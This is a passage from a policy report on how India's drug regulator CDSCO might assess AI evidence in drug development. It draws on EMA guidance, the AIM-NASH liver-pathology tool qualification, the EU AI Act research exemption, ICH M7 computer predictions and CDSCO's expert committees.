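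The rating also depends on what the company does with the results. If the results become part of the evidence for regulatory review, the company should follow EMA's principles for nonclinical development. Its written procedures should cover the AI. Where the international quality rules for laboratory safety studies apply, the company should also consider their advice on computer systems and data integrity. Some uses also need a test on new data and an analysis plan fixed in advance. EMA singles out models that inform the design of the first human trial, because errors in that design could hurt volunteers.

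For rentosertib, the ranking that put TNIK first would still be low-impact, since a regulator can judge the drug without it. The predicted fit of the molecule in TNIK's pocket is harder to classify. If Insilico included it in an application to help explain how the drug works, it would be part of the evidence, even though the measured binding is better evidence of the same thing. EMA sets no minimum for how much a prediction must contribute to the evidence, but it links regulatory impact to the weight of the evidence, so a supporting illustration should need very little checking.

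Timing is a bigger practical problem. The start-up might use its heart model to choose among 200 designs, then decide two years later to cite the prediction for the surviving compound in a trial application. By then it may have lost the record of which model version it used or which compounds were in the training data. If the Indian panel adopted EMA's approach, it could tell companies which few records to keep from the start, without asking them to file anything during discovery.

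### Who else a poor discovery model can hurt

The argument works for weak compounds that fail in the laboratory and for most toxic ones, which animal studies should catch. It is less convincing for a badly chosen target, because the failure may come only in phase 2. BenevolentAI's unsuccessful eczema trial also burdened the patients who took part. Trials of drugs discovered without AI fail in the same way, and ethics committees and consent forms exist partly for that reason.

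Bias is a more serious gap. A model trained mostly on data from one population may overlook targets that matter more in another. In 2005, researchers in Dallas reported two variants of the PCSK9 gene that sharply lower cholesterol. About 2% of African Americans carried one, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 European Americans. The finding helped make PCSK9 a major drug target, and a program trained only on European data might well have ranked the gene lower. Indians are also poorly represented in most large genetic databases. If software misses a target for this reason, the developer may lose nothing, because it can make money from a different drug, but patients go without a treatment.

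EMA's discovery paragraph does ask sponsors to review their models and data for discrimination against "non-majority genotypes and phenotypes", meaning less common genes and traits. But that sentence begins "In this context" and follows the one about evidence for regulatory review. The most natural reading is that the duty applies only when a company submits the results. On that reading, a company that uses a biased model only to choose its targets would not have to check it for bias.

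A drug regulator probably couldn't do much more. CDSCO can assess only the drugs that companies submit, which leaves out any they never thought of. Funders are better placed to act. India's Technology Development Board, which is backing Peptris, could ask applicants to say whose data their models learned from.

The argument doesn't apply to misuse. If someone uses a molecule-design tool to look for toxic substances, the danger comes from the tool working well, and the public rather than the developer bears the risk. The reflection paper does not discuss this.

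Poor performance in discovery can therefore affect others besides the developer. EMA's claim concerns only "regulatory impact", which means a model's effect on an official decision rather than on society. The agency is right about that, and a drug regulator has good reason to leave most discovery models alone.

### Stricter rules once a trial begins

The EMA is much stricter about late-stage trials. Before anyone learns which patients received the drug, the company must freeze its models and document them in the statistical plan. Models may not keep learning during the trial. If a model could affect the main result, the company should first test it on newly collected data from a similar population.

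The paper also restricts the reuse of test data. If Drug A's sponsor retrained its model after missing the safety target, EMA would not let it test the model on the same 400 participants again, because the sponsor would know where the model went wrong and could adjust it to fit those participants. The sponsor would need a completely new test set.

EMA prefers models that people can interpret, but it may accept a "black box" if the developer shows that interpretable models perform worse. For high-risk or high-impact uses in a trial, the agency may ask for the full model design, development logs and training data. The draft had applied this to every model generated for a trial, but the final version narrowed it and exempted methods that EMA has already qualified for the same use.

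Qualification, EMA's procedure for assessing a method before companies rely on it in applications, could help with BIO's complaint that drug companies can't see inside their suppliers' models. For high-risk or high-impact uses, EMA expects the supplier to have given the agency the details through qualification, so the drug company may never need to see them. This suits a specialist supplier with one product, but the maker of a general-purpose model has little reason to seek qualification for each use a drug company might think of.

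### AIM-NASH, a tool approved for one use

EMA announced its first qualification of an AI tool on 20 March 2025, as Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) reported. The tool, AIM-NASH, is made by the Boston company PathAI and scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Qualification means EMA's committee can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in future applications, according to the agency's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*.

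MASH trials need such a tool because pathologists often disagree. They grade each biopsy for fat, inflammation, ballooning (swelling of damaged cells) and fibrosis (scarring). In one of PathAI's studies, pairs of pathologists gave the same inflammation score only 45% of the time. Trials therefore often use two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements.

PathAI trained its models on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had examined over 5,000 biopsies from nine trials. One set of models marks features on an image of the tissue, and another turns their pattern into scores.

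#### The evidence

The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the main test, which used 1,501 biopsies from completed trials of three drugs. Panels of expert pathologists set a reference score for each biopsy. PathAI then compared these reference scores with those of pathologists working alone and pathologists using the tool.

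The table shows agreement with the panel as weighted kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Near misses lower the score less than large errors do.

| Feature | With AIM-NASH | Pathologist alone | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
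| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

PathAI had to show that the tool made agreement worse by no more than 0.1. The tool passed easily on all four features and clearly improved the scores for inflammation and ballooning, on which pathologists disagree most. It made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis.

EMA questioned this comparison because, in a real trial, the tool and one pathologist would replace a panel of three, not a lone reader. In a further analysis by PathAI against a panel's consensus, the tool did slightly worse but stayed within the 0.1 margin. EMA said in its press release that AIM-NASH with one pathologist was less variable than a consensus of three. It was more cautious in the opinion itself, where it found "at least similar variability" to manual reading and an improvement in certain features.

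PathAI also used the tool, without a pathologist, to rescore trials that had already finished. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the original readings showed no statistically significant benefit, but AIM-NASH's scores showed one. In a semaglutide trial, the tool showed a clearer link between dose and response but smaller effects at the lower doses. EMA saw changes in both directions and found no sign of systematic bias. Still, a company that could choose between the two methods after seeing both results would be tempted to pick the one with the more favorable result. This is a good reason for EMA's rule that companies commit to their methods in advance.

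#### The limits

EMA qualified AIM-NASH only for phase 2 and 3 MASH trials, to help select patients and measure results. The laboratory should scan the slides with an Aperio AT2 scanner.

The tool is weakest on early scarring. For separating the two mildest fibrosis stages from the rest, the lower limit of the difference was −0.129, outside the 0.1 margin. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no fibrosis, so there was little evidence at that end of the scale. MASH trials mostly enrol patients at stages 2 and 3. Pathologists using the tool recognised more patients at those stages but also wrongly included more patients from other stages.

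The qualification covers the model only in its current, locked state. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so drug companies must document every later change, even a minor one, in their own marketing applications. A major change may require qualifying the tool again. EMA also says nobody has satisfactorily solved the problem of models getting worse over time.

#### The pathologist's role

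A pathologist must confirm that the sample is usable, look for anything else of note, and accept or reject each of the four scores. The validation results suggest that this review mostly catches gross errors. In the study, pathologists rejected a score when they disagreed with it by two grades or more, which happened in under 2% of cases for every feature. They disagreed by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases.

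The tool did almost as well without a pathologist as with one. Its agreement with the panel on inflammation was 0.416 alone and 0.419 with a pathologist, and the largest gain was for fibrosis, from 0.636 to 0.653. In the FDA's terms, the model's influence is still high even though a person signs off on every score. If the Indian panel recommends human review as a safeguard, it should also ask how often reviewers can overrule the software and how often they do.

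The procedure was slow. PathAI got advice from EMA in 2021, applied in June 2023 and received a positive opinion about 20 months later, in February 2025. The opinion covered one use of one tool. CDSCO could save time by relying on EMA's published evidence, but it would want to check the tool on slides from Indian laboratories. When PathAI rescanned the same slides on one scanner on different days, the scores matched 93% to 96% of the time. When three sites scanned them, the scores matched 85% to 91% of the time.

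### The ten principles

Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* that the two agencies issued ten principles on 14 January 2026 for companies that use AI to develop drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) gives each principle only a sentence or two. The principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence in the nonclinical, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing phases. These phases don't include discovery, so the paragraph on discovery in EMA's reflection paper is still more useful for that stage.

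The table groups the principles by subject and applies them to the start-up's heart prediction. The examples and the grouping are this report's own.

| Subject | Principle | What the start-up might do | What the agencies leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and risk | Clear context of use | State which question the prediction answers and what other evidence it has | How narrow the statement must be |
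| | Risk-based approach | Match its checks to the harm a wrong prediction could do | How to rate the risk |
| | Risk-based performance assessment | Test the model on suitable compounds, and test how staff use its output | Measures and pass marks |
| People and standards | Human-centric by design | Put volunteers' safety ahead of speed | What "human-centric" requires |
| | Adherence to standards | Follow the law and the rules on laboratory quality and cybersecurity | Which standards suit AI |
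| | Multidisciplinary expertise | Involve heart toxicologists as well as programmers | Who must take part |
| Data and design | Data governance and documentation | Record where the data came from and every processing step | How much detail to keep |
| | Model design and development practices | Use suitable data and consider whether people can interpret the model | How much accuracy to give up for a clearer model |
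| Use over time | Life cycle management | Retest the model on a schedule if it stays in use | How often |
| | Clear, essential information | Explain the model's limits and data in plain language | What to tell volunteers |

The principles are not binding. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* (2026) notes that they are not formal industry guidance, though they give an idea of what both regulators may write later. The agencies call them a foundation for good practice and list areas where regulators and standards bodies could work together.

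India could easily endorse all ten principles, but a start-up would learn little from them about what to file, since it could claim to meet them with a two-page note or a 200-page report. PathAI and EMA had to agree on a scale, a reference panel and a margin of 0.1 before anyone could judge whether AIM-NASH performed well. The principles leave such choices to later guidance, while the FDA's seven steps at least set out how a company should make them and when to discuss them with the regulator.

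### The AI Act's research exemption

The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, applies alongside its rules on medicines. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service.

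Lawmakers included the exemption to support innovation and protect the freedom of science, according to recital 25 of the Act, as reproduced by AI Act Explorer. Under the same recital, AI systems that were not built only for research stay under the Act even when researchers use them. A molecule generator built only for research would be exempt, but the Act would still apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a chemist asked about kidney drugs.

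It is less clear how far "scientific research" extends into drug development. The European drug industry's lobby group, EFPIA, argues that the exemption covers AI used solely for research and development of medicines, Pinsent Masons reports. EFPIA also says that even without the exemption, such tools are generally not "high-risk" under the Act, and it opposes further rules, according to Inside Privacy's *EFPIA issues statement on application of the AI Act*. Its members would benefit from both readings, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons also expects most AI used in the life cycle of a medicine to escape the high-risk requirements (*The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, 2026). Losing the exemption would therefore probably change little for the maker of a molecule generator.

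Tools that affect patients are harder to classify. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* says that using a system in real conditions could count as testing that the Act covers, while purely technical checks may not. AIM-NASH was built for trials, which are research, but its scores help decide who may receive an experimental drug. EMA avoided the question by stating that its opinion does not affect requirements under the AI Act or medical device law.

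The research exemption has applied since February 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and appears to have left the exemption unchanged. The amendment mainly delayed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

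### European guidance in 2026

Companies and researchers have asked the European Commission to clarify the exemption, particularly for preclinical research and the development of medical products. The Commission planned guidance on applying the Act during 2026, according to Interoperable Europe, one of its websites. It does not seem to have published an answer on the research exemption by early December.

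The draft transparency guidelines that the Commission published in May hint at how it might read the research exemption. Providers must still meet the transparency rules if they also use a system's output outside scientific research, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026). Those rules mostly cover chatbots and artificial media, so they hardly matter for a toxicity model. But if the Commission read the whole exemption this way, the start-up's heart prediction might no longer be exempt once the company filed it with a regulator. The limit of the exemption would then be close to the line EMA draws between discovery and evidence.

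By June the Commission had also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, including medical devices with AI components, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). The Act's requirements for devices will add to the existing device rules. RAPS's *EMA researchers share regulatory research priorities for AI across the lifecycle* describes a paper by EMA researchers on what regulators still need to study about AI in medicines, but the paper is a research agenda and gives companies no guidance on what to submit. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a Barcelona conference in November called for a more streamlined European framework for AI in healthcare products. CDSCO's task is simpler in this respect because India has no general AI law that could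 overlap with its drug rules.

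## Computer predictions in place of animal tests

The EMA's reason for rating most discovery models as low-impact no longer holds when a company uses a model's prediction to skip an animal study, even if the software is the same.

### One model, two uses

Suppose the Bengaluru start-up's heart model, which uses only a compound's structure, flags 80% of the compounds that disturb the heart's rhythm (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that don't (its specificity). All figures in this example are invented.

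The company first uses the model to rank 1,000 designs, of which 30% would disturb the heart.

| | Disturbs the heart | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clears it | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Model flags it | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If the chemists make only compounds that the model cleared, the risky share falls from 30% to about 9% (60 in 690), which avoids a lot of wasted work. The model misses 60 risky designs per thousand, but those still face laboratory tests on heart cells and then an animal study. It also rejects 70 good designs, which mainly hurts the company.

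Later, the start-up applies for a phase 1 trial and asks CDSCO to accept the prediction instead of an animal study of the heart. Suppose CDSCO agreed to such requests for 1,000 compounds from many companies. Earlier tests have removed most of the bad ones, so assume that 5% still disturb the heart. The model would flag 40 of those 50, and the other ten would reach volunteers without an animal study of the heart.

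Animal studies miss some risky compounds too. The next table is based on the assumption that they catch 70% of risky compounds and have the same specificity as the model.

| Evidence | Risky compounds missed per 1,000 | Safe compounds flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal study alone | 15 | 95 |
| Model alone | 10 | 95 |
| Both, if their errors are unrelated | 3 | About 180 |

On these figures, a company that replaced the animal study with the model would make its trial slightly safer. But the start-up already has the model, so its choice is between using both and using the model alone. Dropping the animal study would raise the number of misses from three to ten.

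The second table also assumes that the model had no part in choosing the compounds, but the start-up's candidate is one of the 690 designs the model cleared. If the company runs the model again, the model will clear all 690 again, including the 60 risky ones, so its sensitivity among these compounds is zero. The first prediction reduced the risk from 30% to 9%, but the company can't count that reduction a second time in its application.

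This is probably the best reason for a drug regulator to ask about discovery at all. CDSCO's forms don't cover it, but it would be enough to ask whether the company used this model, or a similar one, to select the compound. If so, the company would need independent evidence, such as a laboratory measurement.

### The precedent for mutagenic impurities

Regulators already accept computer predictions in place of one laboratory test. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry groups write common guidelines, adopted its M7 guideline in 2014. M7 covers mutagenic impurities, traces of chemicals that can damage DNA and so may cause cancer. They may be left over from manufacturing or form as a drug breaks down. One drug can have dozens of possible impurities, and making enough of each to test in a laboratory would take a long time.

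Lhasa Limited's *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023) set out the procedure. Lhasa makes prediction software for this purpose.

1. The company looks for existing test results on the impurity. If there are none, it turns to prediction.
2. It runs two programs that work in different ways. One applies rules written by experts, for example about chemical groups that react with DNA. The other finds statistical patterns in past test results.
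3. An expert reviews the predictions and checks that they are relevant to this impurity.
4. If both programs predict no mutagenicity, the company treats the impurity as non-mutagenic and doesn't test it.
5. If both predict mutagenicity, the company can run the Ames test. Otherwise it must keep the impurity below a strict limit or show that later manufacturing steps remove it.

The Ames test uses bacteria that can't grow without a particular nutrient. If a chemical causes mutations, some of the bacteria regain the ability to grow without it, and researchers count the colonies. A negative Ames result overrides a computer prediction that a chemical causes mutations. For a drug that people take for many years, the usual limit on a mutagenic impurity is 1.5 micrograms a day.

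Lhasa describes expert review as essential for every impurity, but the guideline calls for expert knowledge only where it is warranted. An expert can overrule either program or settle a disagreement between them, but has to explain why.

Using two programs reduces the number of misses. If each caught 80% of mutagens and their errors were unrelated, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) would get past both. The real improvement is smaller because both kinds of program draw on many of the same past tests and can miss the same mutagens.

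M7 is a useful but limited precedent for the start-up's request. It lets computer predictions replace a test in bacteria, not animals, and only for impurities. The drug itself still needs laboratory tests for damage to genes. Mutagenicity is also unusually easy to predict, because it often comes from a direct chemical reaction with DNA, and researchers have run the Ames test in much the same way on thousands of chemicals. Companies don't normally check a negative prediction in the laboratory, so regulators accept that the predictions will miss a few mutagens. The panel could adopt M7's use of two independent prediction methods, written expert review, and a laboratory test after a positive prediction.

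CDSCO has had little formal say in such guidelines. It has been an ICH observer since 2016, so it can attend meetings and nominate experts to working groups but can't vote (FDAnews, *ICH to Bring India On Board*, 2020). The DCGI of the time said in March 2020 that India would soon become a full member, but that doesn't seem to have happened. ICH had 25 members and 43 observers after its June 2026 meeting (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026). In November it admitted Hong Kong, which had gone from observer to member in three years (*HK joins int'l drug standards body*, 2026).

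Unlike members, observers don't have to implement ICH guidelines. An Indian applicant can still cite M7, because the NDCT Rules let companies plan toxicity studies under international guidelines.

### What India allows, and what it has not explained

Indian law has recognised computer models as a way to test new drugs since March 2023. The Gazette of India's *New Drug and Clinical Trial Amendment Rules 2023* (2023) lists five types of nonclinical method for assessing safety and efficacy:

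- cell-based assays
- organ chips and microphysiological systems, which are small devices where living cells imitate an organ
- "sophisticated computer modeling"
- other test methods based on human biology
- animal studies

The first four are what regulators call new approach methodologies (NAMs), which can replace or reduce animal tests. The amendment doesn't rank the five or define "sophisticated", but the start-up's heart model would presumably qualify.

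The practical change was small. The same clause leaves the general requirements in the Second Schedule, which still requires repeated-dose studies in two species of mammal. A company may file a prediction, but the rules don't define when a prediction is good enough to replace a study. CDSCO can relax the animal requirements where adequate published safety data exist, but a newly designed compound has no such data.

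For now, CDSCO decides case by case. On 12 July 2024 it hosted a workshop on non-animal methods at its Delhi headquarters. Raghuvanshi spoke there about CDSCO's commitment to "human-relevant research", according to the programme, AIC-CCMB's *Human-Relevant Frontiers of Drug Safety and Efficacy* (2024). Officials at the workshop said they would judge each application on the model's context of use, how well the company had validated it and other factors. Participants recommended that CDSCO publish at least minimal guidelines for computer models and define its acceptance criteria.

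The criteria were still missing nineteen months later, which was one of the main findings of *Landscape Analysis on Alternatives to Animal Testing for Drug Development in India* (2026), by the drug company Dr Reddy's Laboratories, the government stem cell institute inStem and two animal advocacy groups. They found that without guidance or a system for validating methods, it was uncertain whether regulators would accept data from non-animal methods. As a result, companies seldom use these methods in formal applications, according to Business Today's *Why animal testing still drives drug approvals in India*.

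In his foreword to the report, Raghuvanshi praised its roadmap, which includes clear acceptance criteria and pilot applications built around non-animal methods, and wrote that the transition "must be evidence driven and phased". Das (2026), in *Non-animal testing can cut drug costs by up to 90%, says report*, quoted stronger words from him about replacing redundant animal tests, but they don't appear in the published foreword. The foreword doesn't commit CDSCO to anything, since the report is another organisation's.

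The strongest examples of the savings of up to 90% in Das's headline are biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines that regulators have already approved. The savings have little to do with AI-designed drugs. Sarfaraz Niazi, a pharmaceutical scientist who also wrote a foreword, told Das that companies should use animal studies only for new chemical entities with unknown mechanisms. A compound that software designed for a little-studied target fits that description well.

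Many of the report's proposals for new compounds don't need AI either. The NDCT Rules call for separate single-dose toxicity studies in mice and rats. ICH guidelines let companies get the same information from repeated-dose studies, and the FDA's drug centre doesn't ask for the separate ones. India also prescribes a guinea pig test for drugs that may make skin sensitive to light, while ICH suggests that companies consider a validated cell test first and generally accepts a negative result as sufficient. CDSCO could save many animals by adopting such changes, without first having to evaluate any AI models.

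A second set of rules may soon add to the pressure. In October 2026 the government committee that oversees animal experiments, which is not part of CDSCO, published draft rules requiring laboratories to use scientifically satisfactory alternatives to live animals wherever possible (Debroy, 2026, *Centre Proposes Stricter Rules For Animal Experiments, Mandates Ethics Oversight, Humane Endpoints*). Institutional ethics committees would generally decide on mild and moderate experiments. Ajaykumar, in *Animal Testing*, fears that this would weaken oversight and wants a national database of validated non-animal methods. The database would also help drug companies, because without it an ethics committee might consider the start-up's model a satisfactory alternative while CDSCO still wanted the animal study.

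### The American steps of 2026

The FDA has explained more fully how it will judge such methods. In March 2026 it published draft guidance on NAMs with four considerations for validation, which National Law Review summarises. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the heart model.

| Consideration | Question | For the heart model |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Which decision will the method support? | Whether to skip the animal heart study before a phase 1 trial |
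| Human biological relevance | Does the method reflect the human biology that matters for this decision? | It may cover one heart channel, but others also affect the rhythm |
| Technical characterisation | Is the method reliable and reproducible? | Results for compounds unlike those in its training data |
| Fit for purpose | Does it perform well enough for its intended role? | Whether missing 20% of risky compounds is acceptable, given the other evidence |

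A method doesn't need formal validation before the FDA will consider it. If it is fit for purpose, it may be enough to address a specific concern as part of a weight-of-evidence assessment, in which reviewers consider all the evidence together. RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* explains that a NAM could, for example, fill a gap where traditional models are unavailable. A model can do this much more easily than it can replace a study the company could have run.

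On 22 September 2026, four days after Raghuvanshi announced the Indian panel, the FDA issued a direct final rule, which agencies use as a shortened procedure when they don't expect objections. The rule replaces many references to "animal" studies in the FDA's drug regulations with "nonclinical" studies, which it defines to explicitly include computer models. It adds no testing requirements. The FDA wants to remove wording that could suggest that only animal tests count as evidence.

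Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant adverse comments and withdraws it. The FDA doesn't appear to have withdrawn it by early December, when the comment period was still open. Congress may require the change anyway. The US House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), a July bill, would give the health department a year to replace the references to animals.

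The American definition covers almost the same five types of method as India's 2023 amendment. On this narrow point, India changed its rules more than three years earlier, but the United States is ahead on guidance and published examples. The FDA now has a public database of cases in which companies used NAMs, though it warns that listing a method doesn't mean it is generally approved. CDSCO could start a similar list of its own case-by-case decisions, without companies' confidential information, and applicants would learn from it even before the panel reported.

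The FDA has also ended six-month monkey studies that it considered unnecessary for monoclonal antibodies, a type of biological drug. Weight-of-evidence assessments can now replace cancer studies that would use more than 1,000 animals per product, according to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026).

### How well do predictions match human toxicity?

Animal studies are an imperfect standard. In 2000 Olson and colleagues looked at 150 compounds that were toxic in people and found that animal studies had shown 71% of the human toxicities, close to the invented 70% in the heart example. But the study included only compounds that had harmed people, so it couldn't measure how often animal tests wrongly flag safe compounds or keep dangerous ones out of human trials.

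Animal tests have sometimes failed to predict serious harm to people. In London in 2006, six volunteers suffered organ failure after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

The FDA often points out that about 90% of drugs that clear animal studies never win approval, as PharmTech (2026) reports. This is weaker evidence against animal tests than it seems, since many of those drugs fail because they don't work, which even a perfect toxicity test would not have predicted.

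Some direct evidence for computer models comes from research on the heart. In 2017 Passini and colleagues at the University of Oxford simulated the effects of 62 drugs on virtual human heart cells. The simulations classified the drugs' risk of causing dangerous heart rhythms with 89% accuracy, compared with about 75% for studies using rabbits. However, the simulations used laboratory measurements of how strongly each drug blocked the heart's ion channels. The start-up's model uses only the compound's structure, so the Oxford result doesn't show that it would do as well. The company could measure its compound's effect on these channels and run a similar simulation, which would provide evidence independent of the model that chose the compound.

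The FDA said in March 2026 that several validated NAMs had outperformed animal models in predicting how people respond to drugs. Such results support using a particular method to predict a particular kind of harm, but they don't show that computer models can replace animals in general. A model that is accurate for well-known drugs may be less accurate for the unfamiliar structures that generative software produces.

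A better test would compare whole testing programmes. According to the Dr Reddy's report, the FDA has suggested a randomised study in which some new drugs would get three months of animal testing supported by AI and others would get six months, with or without AI. This would help show whether the extra three months of animal testing reveal anything that AI misses. Because serious toxicity is rare, the study would probably need many drugs.

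### Where organs interact

The strongest argument for keeping animal studies is that drugs pass through a whole body. In its September rule, the FDA noted that these studies may remain important where toxicity arises from complex interactions, including those between organs.

The allergy drug terfenadine blocks a channel in heart muscle, but the liver normally turns almost all of it into a harmless product before it reaches the heart. When patients also took certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs that slowed the liver enzyme responsible, terfenadine built up in the blood and some of them died. Its maker withdrew it from the American market in 1998. A model of the heart channel would have flagged terfenadine but couldn't have predicted when it would be dangerous. The liver can also turn a harmless compound into one that affects the heart, and a model based only on the original compound's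 structure would miss that.

Animals have livers, so an animal study has some chance of catching such effects. It may still miss them, because animal livers break down many drugs differently from human ones, and healthy animals in a standard study aren't taking a second drug. Researchers can combine models of several organs, but Niazi acknowledges in his foreword that non-animal methods still have difficulty with multi-organ effects, the immune system and long-term exposure. A prediction about one heart channel can't replace the months of animal dosing that the Indian schedule specifies for drugs people will take long-term.

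The start-up could instead ask CDSCO to waive only the separate heart study, with the model and a laboratory channel test as supporting evidence. It has to run repeated-dose studies anyway, and ICH guidelines encourage companies to add other measurements to them where feasible, so it could monitor the heart's rhythm in those animals. This approach would use fewer animals, and a wrong prediction would still have a good chance of being caught before the first volunteer took the drug.

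## Who would review AI evidence at CDSCO

If the Bengaluru start-up asked CDSCO to waive its animal heart study, CDSCO officers would check the application first, then probably refer it to a Subject Expert Committee (SEC).

### How an SEC works

CDSCO's *The Subject Expert Committees Guidance Document* (2025) sets out the procedure. Each SEC covers an area of medicine and has eight members, one pharmacologist and seven specialists. CDSCO draws them from larger panels of experts. A meeting needs at least four members, including a pharmacologist. The start-up's kidney drug would presumably go to the SEC for cardiology and nephrology.

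1. The CDSCO division handling the application writes questions for the committee.
2. At least five days before the meeting, the members receive the questions and the company's briefing material, which includes a one-page summary. The company sees the questions too.
3. The company presents its case in about 20 to 25 slides, preferably with no more than six lines of six words on each, and answers questions.
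4. The members try to reach a consensus. They may also vote, in which case the majority prevails.
5. They recommend approval, approval with changes, rejection or further discussion with more data, and give their reasons. The minutes are due the same day, and the final version should reach the company within seven working days.

CDSCO then makes the decision. If an SEC rejects an application, the company can take it to a Technical Committee, which can overrule the SEC.

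Later SECs should not depart from an earlier decision without a strong reason, so the first few decisions on AI evidence are important. If one committee accepted a weak model, the next could find it harder to refuse a similar one.

### Whether the members could judge a model

The guidance lists pharmacology, clinical research, statistics, epidemiology, medical devices, regulatory affairs and ethics among the members' fields, along with "other related fields". It doesn't mention AI or computer modelling, or reserve a seat for a specialist in either. The quorum for vaccines should include a paediatrician and an immunologist, so CDSCO could make a similar rule for applications that rely on a model.

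Members need at least ten publications and a record in clinical trials or drug development. A toxicologist who builds prediction models could qualify, but a machine-learning researcher who has never worked on drugs probably could not. The guidance doesn't show whether any current member has experience with AI, though a good statistician could ask many of the right questions without it.

The cardiologists on the start-up's committee would know how dangerous an irregular heartbeat is, and the pharmacologist would know about ion channels. But they could easily miss that the company had already used the same model to choose the compound, so a second favourable prediction would add no evidence. The guidance has about 40 sample questions for SEC meetings, and none concerns a computer model. The problem might never come up if the CDSCO officer who wrote the questions for this meeting also overlooked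 it.

CDSCO could also send the model to a separate expert committee under rule 100 of the NDCT Rules. But the committee has 60 days to give its advice, which could take longer than the 30 working days CDSCO has to decide on a trial of a drug discovered in India. If CDSCO waited for the advice and didn't reply to the company within that limit, the trial would have permission by default.

### The "biggest pain point"

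In April 2026 Raghuvanshi acknowledged that the SECs were still CDSCO's biggest problem because outside experts had limited availability, according to Rahul Koul's *CDSCO reforms cut trial approval timelines by over 50%* (2026). He also said that CDSCO had consistently approved clinical trials within 150 days over the past year, cutting approval times by more than 50%.

The article gives no baseline for that reduction. If CDSCO measured both periods the same way, approvals used to take more than 300 days. But "within 150 days" sounds like a maximum, and the earlier figure could have been an average.

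The 150 days is also longer than the legal limit of 90 working days, or about 126 calendar days, that the NDCT Rules set for most trial applications. This may be because it includes the time companies spend answering CDSCO's queries, though the article doesn't say so. If it does, questions about a model's training data could add to the delay unless the company had settled them at a pre-submission meeting.

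### The plan for 1,500 scientific staff

Raghuvanshi's remedy is to do more of the review inside CDSCO, though the SECs will remain. "A regulator without in-house scientific depth will always be reactive," he told Das. The government has approved about 1,500 posts for scientific staff in clinical science, biological drugs, statistics, engineering and project management, according to Das's *CDSCO tightens quality net with audits, scientific cadre overhaul*.

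About 40% of the posts, or roughly 600, will be flexible or contractual, so that CDSCO can bring in specialists as technology changes. AI isn't on the list of disciplines, but these posts would be the obvious place for AI specialists. However, Raghuvanshi wants permanent staff because outside experts can't replace "institutional memory", and specialists on short contracts may not provide much of it either.

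There seems to be no public figure for how many of the 1,500 experts CDSCO had hired by early December 2026. *Govt Plans CDSCO Restructuring, 1,500+ Subject Experts to Be Hired* (Farhat, 2026) reported that in April a junior health minister, Anupriya Patel, said they "are going to be hired". CDSCO's hiring record gives reason for caution. In December 2023, 303 of its 504 drug inspector posts were vacant, according to Medical Dialogues, although a parliamentary committee had recommended in 2012 that it fill such gaps with short-term contracts.

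CDSCO has some technical staff on the device side. In August 2026 the health ministry promoted 21 medical device inspectors, which the device industry's association welcomed as a boost to CDSCO's engineering expertise (ETV Bharat, *Health Ministry Promotes 21 Medical Device Inspectors In CDSCO, Bolsters Engineering Expertise*, 2026). People with engineering training don't necessarily have experience with machine learning. But CDSCO already asks makers of AI medical software about their data and performance, so drug reviewers could start by consulting the colleagues who read the answers.

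CDSCO's leadership may change before the panel reports. Raghuvanshi's term ends on 1 March 2027, and the ministry has shortlisted 11 candidates for the post, according to Mint's *Health ministry shortlists 11 candidates for top drug regulator post*. New recruitment rules let people with a master's degree in computer science apply for the first time, but they still need 15 years' experience in areas such as drug testing, clinical trials or device oversight.

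### AI for CDSCO's own work

CDSCO is also trying to use AI itself. In April 2026 it launched a hackathon with IndiaAI, the agency that runs the national AI mission. IndiaAI's draft rules describe CDSCO's review process as "manual and document-intensive". Three months later Raghuvanshi said that more than 99% of CDSCO's regulatory processes were digital, according to Express Pharma. Both descriptions can be true, because officers may still have to read uploaded files line by line.

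IndiaAI's *CDSCO Health Innovation Acceleration Hackathon* sets six tasks:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove identities | Replace a trial patient's name and ID number |
| Summarise documents | Condense an application, a side-effect report or an SEC meeting |
| Check completeness | Find a missing fee receipt in a trial application |
| Sort reports of serious side effects | Put deaths first and flag duplicates |
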